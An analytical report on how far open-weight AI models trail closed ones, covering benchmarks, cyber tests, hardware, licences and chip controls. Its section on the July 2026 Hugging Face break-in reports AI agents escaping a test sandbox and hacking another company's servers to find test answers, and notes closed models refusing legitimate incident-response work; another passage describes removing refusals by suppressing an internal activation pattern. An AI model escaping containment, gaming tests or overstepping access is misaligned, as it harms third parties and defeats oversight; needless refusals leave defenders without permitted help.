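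The change from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. The earlier average covers almost three years, but the later one covers only five months, so one or two releases could have moved it.

Epoch thinks its four-month figure may be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks supports this. It measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each score threshold, usually set every five percentage points. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, by accident or on purpose, or keep adjusting it until it does well on them. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap a little, because testers who don't want to send secret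 questions to a Chinese developer often run its model on another company's servers, which may not run it properly.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated that they were 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The estimate used data from the evaluator METR, which measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Mozilla also found that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. But METR reported in November 2026 that task lengths at the frontier were doubling about every 3.6 months, faster than either of Mozilla's trends.

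### Tests of hacking skill

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, so a short lag in that skill would do the most to undermine restricted access. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers tests on 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, and on simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself.

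On the 70 tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On a simulated company network called The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Taking over this network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI is less confident in the network result because it comes from fewer tests and because a model may stall either from a lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan.

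The resulting lag of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI warned that the result did not show whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with the strongest American models. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. In tests on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best closed models did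 so for 20 flaws on average.

The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems without human help. AISI had said much the same of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced less than four months before Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights. Open models caught up very quickly if one success in ten attempts counts as having the ability, but not if an attacker needs a model that usually succeeds.

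In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's hacking index, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. That is towards the long end of AISI's range, but the tests differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the gap had widened again since the summer.

### Why the estimates disagree

Testers' estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the closed frontier range from two to eight months. CAISI (2026) gave the eight-month estimate when it evaluated the model in April.

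CAISI estimated an ability θᵢ for each model *i* and a difficulty δⱼ for each benchmark task *j* by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It modelled the chance that a model solves a task as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty are the same. It gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

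On the resulting scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, close to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, or 460 points more, which multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closed model with a similar score | Lag |
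|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI's 70 hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network | None given; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
| CAISI's benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

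The choice of tests explains most of this spread. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on a school mathematics contest and nearly tied with it on graduate-level science questions. Both tests are public, and both are now so easy for strong models that a better one can't pull far ahead. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 44% to 60% on a private CAISI test that asks models to rewrite programs in another programming language, and by 46% to 63% on a mostly private test of abstract reasoning.

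CAISI took some precautions against favouring American models, which matters because a government competing with China might want to find a large gap. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran DeepSeek's model on machines it had rented itself, and checked the set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

Even a single evaluator can get different lags in different fields. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar to the six-months-older GPT-5.2 in overall ability, but to the four-months-older Opus 4.6 in hacking skill. On Epoch's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open models were about seven months behind.

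The lag depends on what the model is used for, so no single result here is the true lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro may be two months behind for someone who wants help with coursework, but it is probably closer to eight months behind for a company that wants an agent to rewrite its old software.

### The Kimi models and the end of 2026

Kimi K3 ranked third on a combination of nine tests when Moonshot announced it in July, behind GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. On another index, the model was still 95 days behind the frontier when its weights came out.

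That figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) by Sebastian Raschka, a language-model researcher. Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests in its main index, which makes old and new scores hard to compare, so Raschka uses a fixed version of a separate index from the same firm. According to HeadTopics' Japanese summary, *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, he starts from the day a developer published the weights and looks back for a publicly available closed model with an equal or better score. Most major open models since 2024 were two to six months behind when their weights were published. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

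Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. By Raschka's measure, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old, and so came closer to the frontier than the other recent models in the summary. Within days Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that it led Artificial Analysis' main index. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown by 29 days to 93. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 that day and Fable 5.2 scored 368. Dborin had forecast in *Prediction*, a post on the blog of the AI company Doubleword, that a frontier open model would come out on 3 December.

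Open-weight models look further behind when they are ranked on real use. Agent Arena ranks models on long tasks that people give them, using signals such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. After more than 17,500 sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro was first among open models but thirteenth overall, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. That rank may exaggerate the gap, since one company can hold several of the places above it.

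Moonshot's own results, which one would expect to favour its model, are also uneven. On a test of command-line work, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5. On a scientific version of that test, it scored 38.1%, against 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

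### How a steady lag can hide a growing gap

A four-month lag means a larger gap in capability when models improve quickly. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every *D* months, a model *L* months behind handles tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*).

| Doubling time | Four months behind | Seven months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 times shorter | 2 times shorter |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 2.2 times shorter | 3.8 times shorter |

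Even if open models stay the same number of months behind, the lag can come to matter more. In March 2025 the best models could handle tasks of about an hour. With a seven-month doubling time, a model four months behind would have managed about 40 minutes, a difference of 20 minutes. By November 2026 the best public models could handle up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. With a 3.6-month doubling time, a model four months behind would manage about 12.5 hours, a difference of more than 14 hours. This comparison is only an illustration, because the lags come from other tests and METR has not shown that open models trail by the same amount on its tasks.

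Whether the gap matters depends on the task. Checking one program for flaws might take a skilled person only a few hours. Once open models can do that much work, the frontier's lead won't matter to a hospital that needs such a check, unless an attacker uses a frontier model to look for flaws that the hospital's model misses.

The same effect can make a gap look small. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's estimate that the average difference in benchmark scores fell from about 8 percentage points in January 2024 to almost zero in February 2025, after the release of DeepSeek-R1. But Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind closed models when it was released. The two estimates used different tests, but both could be right even if they had used the same test. If closed models have barely improved on a test for four months, an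 open model that matches their score from four months ago is almost level with today's best. Mozilla found that the gap later widened to 3.3 points, as closed models that reason at length before answering pulled ahead.

### What the figures leave out

Most of these estimates compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Epoch can include a model only if enough public test results exist for it, and it warns that the leading laboratories don't always release their best models. CAISI was able to test Mythos Preview, and its results suggest how much a withheld model can change the estimated gap. On the private test of rewriting programs, Mythos Preview scored 80% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, so leaving out Mythos Preview would make little difference. On the Chrome flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%, so a comparison of only public models would have missed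 almost half of GLM-5.2's distance from the frontier.

The gap is wider when it includes models that only a lab's employees use. If open models trail the public frontier by four months, and the public frontier trails the lab's internal models by 15 weeks, as it did with Mythos Preview, a person who relies on open models is about seven and a half months behind the lab's staff. The gap between the companies themselves is smaller, because open developers also use their models before publishing them.

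The hacking tests also make open models look worse than they are for some users, because they leave out the filters that closed developers place around their models. CAISI and AISI switched these filters off to measure the most each model could do, but ordinary customers get the models with the filters on. A security tester without Anthropic's approval may therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger Claude model that declines the request.

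These lags are for the largest open models, which most people can't run on their own machines. Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla compared models running on commercial servers. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leading closed model, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below it.

### Could a few months' lead be decisive?

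A lead of a few months probably wasn't decisive in 2026. A rival to Mythos Preview was on general sale within about three months, and Anthropic hadn't driven its competitors out of business in that time. A few months is long enough to repair or exploit many software flaws, but hardly long enough to build a major data centre or equip an army.

The main reason to expect the lag to change is that AI may speed up AI research. Suppose open developers are four months behind and keep their present pace, while a leading laboratory uses its models to work twice as fast. After a year, the laboratory has made two years' worth of progress. Open models are only at the level the laboratory reached after four months, so they are now eight months behind, and the lag keeps growing.

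If open developers instead get the same speed-up as soon as their models are as good as the laboratory's were when its speed-up began, they stay four months behind, although each month now brings twice as much progress. That lag could still be decisive if the leader gained an important capability during those four months, such as being able to disable a rival's computer systems, and was willing to use it before anyone else had it.

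So the argument depends on whether open developers can use a good model to speed up research as effectively as the leaders can. Running thousands of AI systems as researchers and testing their ideas takes a lot of computing power, and the largest closed developers have the most. Closed laboratories could also pull ahead by training their models continuously on feedback from users, Lambert suggests in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). Someone who downloads an open model and runs it privately gives its developer no such feedback.

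The lag estimates so far don't show the leading closed developers pulling further ahead. AISI's estimates of the lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and the summer of 2026, the lag on Epoch's general index changed by only a month, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came within about nine weeks of the public frontier in November. But a laboratory that did pull further ahead might keep its best models for its own research. The public frontier would then advance only as fast as the laboratory chose to release weaker models, and open models could appear to be keeping up.

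## Can people run and adapt strong models without the big developers?

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own a machine that can run it at a useful speed. That requires chips with enough fast memory to hold the model's weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes.

### How much memory a model needs

The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each. Developers often store two bytes per parameter, but people who run a model can usually round the numbers to one byte or half a byte (*quantisation*) and lose only a little accuracy. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 13.5 GB, GLM-5.2 (744 billion) needs 372 GB and Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) needs 1.4 TB.

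The real files are larger than half a byte (4 bits) per parameter would imply, because developers round only some of the numbers to that size. Runpod, a company that rents out chips, calculates that Kimi K3 averages about 4.49 bits per parameter. Nvidia's half-byte version of GLM-5.2 is 465 GB. Running it requires at least 558 GB, according to vLLM's *GLM-5.2* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models.

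| Model | Estimate at half a byte | Actual weights | What can run it | Rough cost of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 27-billion-parameter model | 13.5 GB | About 14.6 GB | One gaming card with 24 GB | Under $2,500, even for a 32 GB card |
| GLM-5.2 | 372 GB | 465 GB | A server with eight data-centre chips | Hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Kimi K3 | 1.4 TB | 1.56 TB | A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips | Hundreds of thousands of dollars |

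The server prices are approximate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts specialised AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each, and each server needs eight. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight B300s or eight of AMD's MI355X chips for Kimi K3.

Even the small model, with 27 billion parameters, barely fits on a 24 GB gaming card, which holds about 22.4 gibibytes (GiB), the slightly larger unit that Epoch AI used for its calculation. The model's weights take up 13.6 GiB, a cache of intermediate results for a text of about 8,000 tokens takes another 6.6, and other software takes about 2, for a total of 22.2. But a model that reasons at length may write 20,000 tokens, which increases the cache to about 15 GiB. The model would then not fit even on a 32 GB card unless its user also compressed the cache.

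### Why a fast model can still need a huge machine

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are *mixture-of-experts* models. Most of each model consists of separate blocks, called experts, and a small component selects a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so it uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. That reduces the arithmetic about 27-fold.

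The memory requirement stays the same, because the next token may need different experts. Suppose someone keeps GLM-5.2 on a solid-state drive and loads the experts as they are needed. The roughly 40 billion parameters used for each token take up about 20 GB at half a byte each. A good drive reads perhaps 10 GB a second, so the model would produce one token every two seconds, and a 1,000-token answer would take more than half an hour. Keeping the busiest experts in memory would speed this up, but the owner would then have to buy some of the memory that the drive was meant to replace.

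### How far behind is a home computer?

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared frontier models with the best open models that fit on one top gaming graphics card, which cost under $2,500. The open models matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, a little over 7 months on two tests of academic knowledge, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Epoch warned that the lag in everyday use might be longer than benchmarks suggest, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. The LM Arena result is consistent with that.

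Epoch AI had not updated the estimate by late November 2026, and there is reason to doubt that it still holds. The largest open models are now far too large to fit on a gaming card. In *The Desktop Frontier*, an optimistic talk about home computing, Osman (2026) forecast that a single 32 GB card would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was already several months behind closed models when it came out, so if the forecast is right, someone with a good gaming computer will be about two years behind the frontier.

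Any fixed level of AI ability quickly becomes cheap. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. A teenager who wants a tutor can wait for prices to fall, since school mathematics won't get harder, but a hospital can't wait because it has to defend itself against the latest hacking models.

### At home, on a rented server or through a host

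Running a model at home gives its user the most independence, but home computers can only fit small models. People who want to run a large one usually have to use somebody else's hardware.

One way is to rent a server. Hyperstack, which rents out chips, explains how to run Kimi K3 on 32 of Nvidia's older H100s for $64 an hour. That is about $1,500 a day, which a hospital could afford in an emergency, but a year of continuous use would cost about $560,000. CoreWeave, which also rents out chips, lets customers upload the weights themselves and choose which chips to use. The customer decides which version of the model to run and whether to filter its answers. The company that owns the machines can still close the account, and a government can order it to do so.

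The cheaper way is to pay an independent host that runs an open model and charges by the token. APXML's *GLM-5.2* lists a price of $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, the latter about a ninth of what Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2. If checking a program for flaws took ten million input tokens and one million output tokens, the hospital would pay $18.40. Hosts can charge so little because their chips can serve many customers each time they read the weights from memory. A hospital's own server would stand idle for much of the day.

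A host can read its customers' requests and refuse them, just as Anthropic can. But GLM-5.2's permissive licence lets any company sell access to it. If one host turns a customer away, the customer can get the same model from another, whereas anyone who wants Mythos 5.2 has to meet Anthropic's conditions.

Renting and hosting therefore weaken a developer's control over who may use its model. They also make users depend on the companies that own data centres and on the governments of the countries where those data centres are.

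### Why equal weights don't mean equal power

Two people with the same weights can have very different amounts of AI, because one may be able to run thousands of times as many copies. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. At Hyperstack's price, running one copy of Kimi K3 continuously for those three months would cost about $141,000, which the hospital would struggle to pay. Anthropic's spending would have covered about 70,000 copies. The comparison is crude, since Anthropic spends much of the money on training and its own models may cost more or less to run.

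Running more copies of a model helps most when a task rewards repeated attempts. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw in a program, and the runs are independent. Someone who can afford twenty runs has an 88% chance of finding the flaw (1 − 0.9²⁰), compared with 10% for someone who has the same weights but can afford only one run.

Being able to run fewer copies of a model matters when people are competing. A teenager's AI tutor is no worse because a company is running 70,000 tutors. But in Zuckerberg's example, where everyone has a superhuman lawyer, the richer side in a lawsuit could run a thousand copies while the poorer side runs one. Open weights would not make the two sides equal, though the poorer side would still be much better off than with no such lawyer.

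### What Hugging Face does

People often call Hugging Face the "GitHub of machine learning", after the website where programmers share code (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026). Hugging Face held almost 1.9 million models by August 2025. Developers upload a model's weights with a page describing the model, and the site keeps earlier versions so users can go back to one that worked better.

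Other people then adapt the model. Z.ai's full version of GLM-5.2 needs 1,786 GB of memory, and its one-byte version needs 893 GB. Nvidia made the half-byte version and published it on the same site. Members also share datasets, software and small web applications called Spaces, where visitors can try a model without installing anything.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* used the site's records from June 2020 to August 2025 to measure how concentrated downloads were. The researchers counted at most one download per user per day. For many results, they also excluded models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses.

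Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads, and the top hundred developers for more than 90%. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty later grew from about 20% to over 50%, even when downloads of adapted models are credited to the developer of the original. Between 2022 and 2025, the share going to companies of all kinds fell from 69% to 37%, while the share going to individual users rose from 17% to 39%.

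The study also uses a standard index of concentration, which adds up the squares of the market shares. A monopoly scores 1, and four equal competitors score 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. In 2021 the index was about 0.3 for developers and about 0.6 for countries. It then fell steeply, but began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen grew popular.

Groups that the study calls intermediaries do much of the adapting, repackaging other people's models to run on less powerful machines. Three of them accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the study's final year. Quantised models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025.

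However, these figures mostly concern small models. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, about 1,800 times fewer than GLM-5.2 and small enough for a phone. The mean was 20.8 billion because a minority of users downloaded very large models. Only about a fifth of downloads were of models that generate text, and many of the rest were for making images or sorting documents. The market for such models can be diverse while almost everyone still goes to a few companies for the most capable AI. The paper cites earlier work finding that closed models had about 80% of usage and 95% of revenue.

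### What weights allow that a service does not

Someone with a model's weights can record its internal activity as it runs, switch parts of it off and see what changes, while a subscriber to a closed model sees only its inputs and outputs.

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied thirteen open-weight chat models and found that their refusals depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. Suppressing the pattern made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The finding showed how shallow some safeguards were, which was useful both to people who design them and to people who want to remove them. Closed developers do similar research on their own models, but outsiders can't repeat it.

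A downloaded model also stays the same, so other researchers can run it years later to check a result. A provider may update or retire a hosted model halfway through an experiment. Researchers can also test a downloaded model without its developer's cooperation, as the US government's testers did when they ran DeepSeek's model on rented machines.

Adapting a model can take far more memory than running it. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer has to track how each one is changing. Fully retraining GLM-5.2 this way would take about 12 TB of memory. The medical laboratory would more likely leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter, which needs much less memory.

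Researchers also can't answer every question about a model from its weights alone. If a model behaves oddly, they may want to know whether its training data is the cause, but developers increasingly keep that data private. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. Findings from an open model may not hold for a stronger closed one, which is often the one that worries researchers most.

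### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent system, apparently acting without human direction, had broken into part of its network. The company did not know whose models the system used. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own.

OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype could exploit software flaws. It had switched off their usual safeguards to measure their full ability and put them in a sandbox with no direct internet access. The models escaped the sandbox, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to look for them.

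According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 10 and 13 July. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity from an earlier run of the same test, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken over an internal service, which it then shut down. It resumed its hacking tests two days later. It did not notice suspicious signs of the July break-in until the 19th, three days after Hugging Face had told the public. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging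 Face had already done so.

Hugging Face had detected the intruders with the help of AI that sorts its security alerts. To find out what they had done, staff then had to examine a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried closed models through commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

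The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran on the company's own machines. They finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Open models also helped them decipher most of what the agents had encrypted, according to a passage from Hugging Face's second report quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Because the staff ran the model themselves, neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

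GLM-5.2 was then a month old and weaker than the models that carried out the attack, but this hardly mattered because analyzing an attack's logs is easier than carrying out the attack. The incident doesn't show whether an open model could have stopped an attack in progress. The agents' goal was also to get test answers, not to make money or cause destruction, so a hostile attacker might have been harder to deal with.

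Delangue told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks went further and said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do anyway. In its more careful written account, Hugging Face describes the episode as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack.

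A defender of restricted access could reply that the mistake was not approving Hugging Face in advance. OpenAI added the company to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme after the break-in, and earlier approval there or at Anthropic might have prevented the refusals. But Hugging Face would still have had to send another company a log containing its own credentials. If it had chosen OpenAI, it would have unknowingly sent them to the company whose models had just attacked it.

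The break-in also showed how much open models depend on one website, which weakens the case for them. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with any public model. But if an intruder altered a popular model unnoticed, everyone who downloaded it afterwards would get the altered version. People who already had a copy would be safe and could compare it with the new one.

Hugging Face had suitable machines and people who knew how to use them, and it is also unclear how many other organisations could do what it did. One reader of its disclosure asked whether smaller organisations could manage with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which would fit on a gaming graphics card. Another replied that four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers can run GLM-5.2. Four Sparks together have 512 GB of memory, less than vLLM's minimum for the half-byte version, so they would probably need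 a more heavily compressed version. The reply did not settle whether the small Qwen model would be good enough, which a hospital would have to find out before it was attacked.

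## Who decides whether strong open models keep coming?

Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 in July because Z.ai had trained the model and published its weights a month earlier. The people who share models through the site can copy a strong model, compress it and retrain it for special purposes, but they could not have made one like GLM-5.2. So far they have depended on a few well-funded companies for strong models.

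Most adapted models descend from very few originals. Roughly 40% of new derivatives on Hugging Face start from Alibaba's Qwen models, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The many people who make those derivatives depend on Alibaba to decide whether there will be a new Qwen to adapt.

### The suppliers and their motives

Most of the strongest open models in late 2026 come from Chinese companies, chiefly Moonshot, Z.ai (Zhipu), DeepSeek and Alibaba. In mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to whichever model they choose. That figure probably overstates their share of all AI use, since many large customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The main American suppliers of open models are Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, a startup founded by former OpenAI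 executives.

Developers have no obvious reason to give away models that are so expensive to build. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the cost of competing seriously at billions of dollars and finds that very few businesses have "a real monetary reason" to do it. Nvidia is the clearest exception, since cheaper models leave its customers with more to spend on chips. The investor Tunguz reports that Nvidia has committed $26 billion over five years to open models.

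Z.ai published its models' weights to get noticed and trusted. Its flagship model was closed in 2024, but the success of DeepSeek's open R1 model changed its leaders' minds, according to a product director quoted in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Publishing weights made the company famous, and some people who heard of it then paid for its hosted service. The director added that American customers would not accept a service run by a Chinese company if the weights weren't public.

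The Chinese government has its own reasons to want strong open models. DeepSeek's founder told investors that China has only 5% of America's computing power. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights partly make up for this, because programmers around the world improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to run them. Chinese banks, ministries and soldiers can also use the models offline, where no foreign company can cut them off.

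The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, argues that China is trying to make other countries dependent on its AI. It says Chinese developers are bearing heavy losses with the help of state funds and subsidised computing, and will raise prices once customers find it hard to leave. The committees were arguing for restrictions, but charging low prices and raising them later would be an ordinary commercial strategy even without help from Beijing.

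Most of these motives are strongest for a company or country that is behind. Z.ai, for example, published its weights to win new customers. A developer that catches up has more to sell, so it gives up more by publishing. If open models ever reach the frontier, their developers may therefore have less reason to keep publishing weights.

### Signs of closure

Meta became known in AI for its downloadable Llama models but kept its Muse Spark model closed. Alibaba also kept its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed in November 2026. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson connect Alibaba's decision with official concern about hacking, but the company also had a commercial reason. It had already kept Qwen 3 Max closed, and Chinese media reported in January that its engineers wanted to publish full weights while managers cared more about revenue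 from the hosted service.

Z.ai still publishes its flagship's weights but now limits which companies can sell access to the model. Tunguz reports that any company with more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months must pass a Z.ai security review before it sells access to GLM-5.3. The hospital could still download the model, and a small host could still offer it. But a company such as Amazon or Microsoft would need Z.ai's approval to sell access, a mild version of what Anthropic requires for Mythos.

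Licences differ a good deal in what they allow:

| Model | Licence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | Keep the copyright notice |
| OpenAI's GPT-OSS | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices and mark changes |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | OpenMDW-1.1 | Keep the licence and notices |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) | Modified MIT | Very large commercial products must display the model's name |
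| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's own | Hosts with over $10 billion in revenue need a security review |
| Meta's Llama 3 | Meta's own | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need permission |

The House committees note that some newer Chinese licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. But a stricter licence on a new model doesn't change the terms of an old one. GLM-5.2's MIT licence, for example, has no clause that lets Z.ai revoke it.

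However, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Tencent released those of Hy4 the same month. Both companies did so only after reducing their models' ability to carry out attacks.

American companies also release open models, but these are weaker. Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, scored 47.7 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 53.9 for Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-OSS is more than a year old. Thinking Machines has released an open model called Inkling, but the company used Kimi K2.5 to produce some of the early data for refining it, according to Gordon's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). If Chinese companies stopped releasing open models, American open developers would lose both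 a competitor and a source of training data.

### Chips

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per token of text for each parameter in use. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so training such a model on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest Chinese training runs to date are roughly that size, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

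An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. Ten thousand of them could finish the run in about two months, but 750 would need just over two years. A developer without enough chips has to train a smaller model, use less data or wait.

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in other countries. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close that gap. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users. Arrangements for computing power equivalent to more than about 750 H100s need a licence, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Data centres already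 providing these services have 90 days to get one.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents most of its computing power and prefers overseas providers. A person who knows its operations told Reuters (via The Business Times) that losing all overseas access could stretch the time between major releases from six months to twelve or more. Kimi K4 might then not appear until mid-2027. If closed models kept improving but no open model improved on Kimi K3.1 Pro before 1 July 2027, open models' lag behind closed ones would grow from 64 days at K3.1 Pro's release to 303 days, or about ten months.

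That is a pessimistic case. It relies on an anonymous source and assumes that no other open developer improves on Kimi K3.1 Pro either. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Still, the rule could slow open models more than anything Washington has done to the models themselves.

Chip controls may also have encouraged openness. A company with few chips can't serve millions of customers well, so it loses less by letting others run its model. If Cheung and Wang are right that open weights are China's response to a shortage of computing power, tighter controls would lead to fewer strong Chinese models but make their developers more likely to publish them.

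### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its model to learn a difficult kind of software repair at which it succeeds 1% of the time. The model needs about a hundred attempts to produce one success to learn from. A stronger model might succeed on the first try. The developer can send thousands of such problems to the stronger model, throw away the answers that fail automatic tests, and train its own model to reproduce the rest. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) compares the two models to a teacher and a student.

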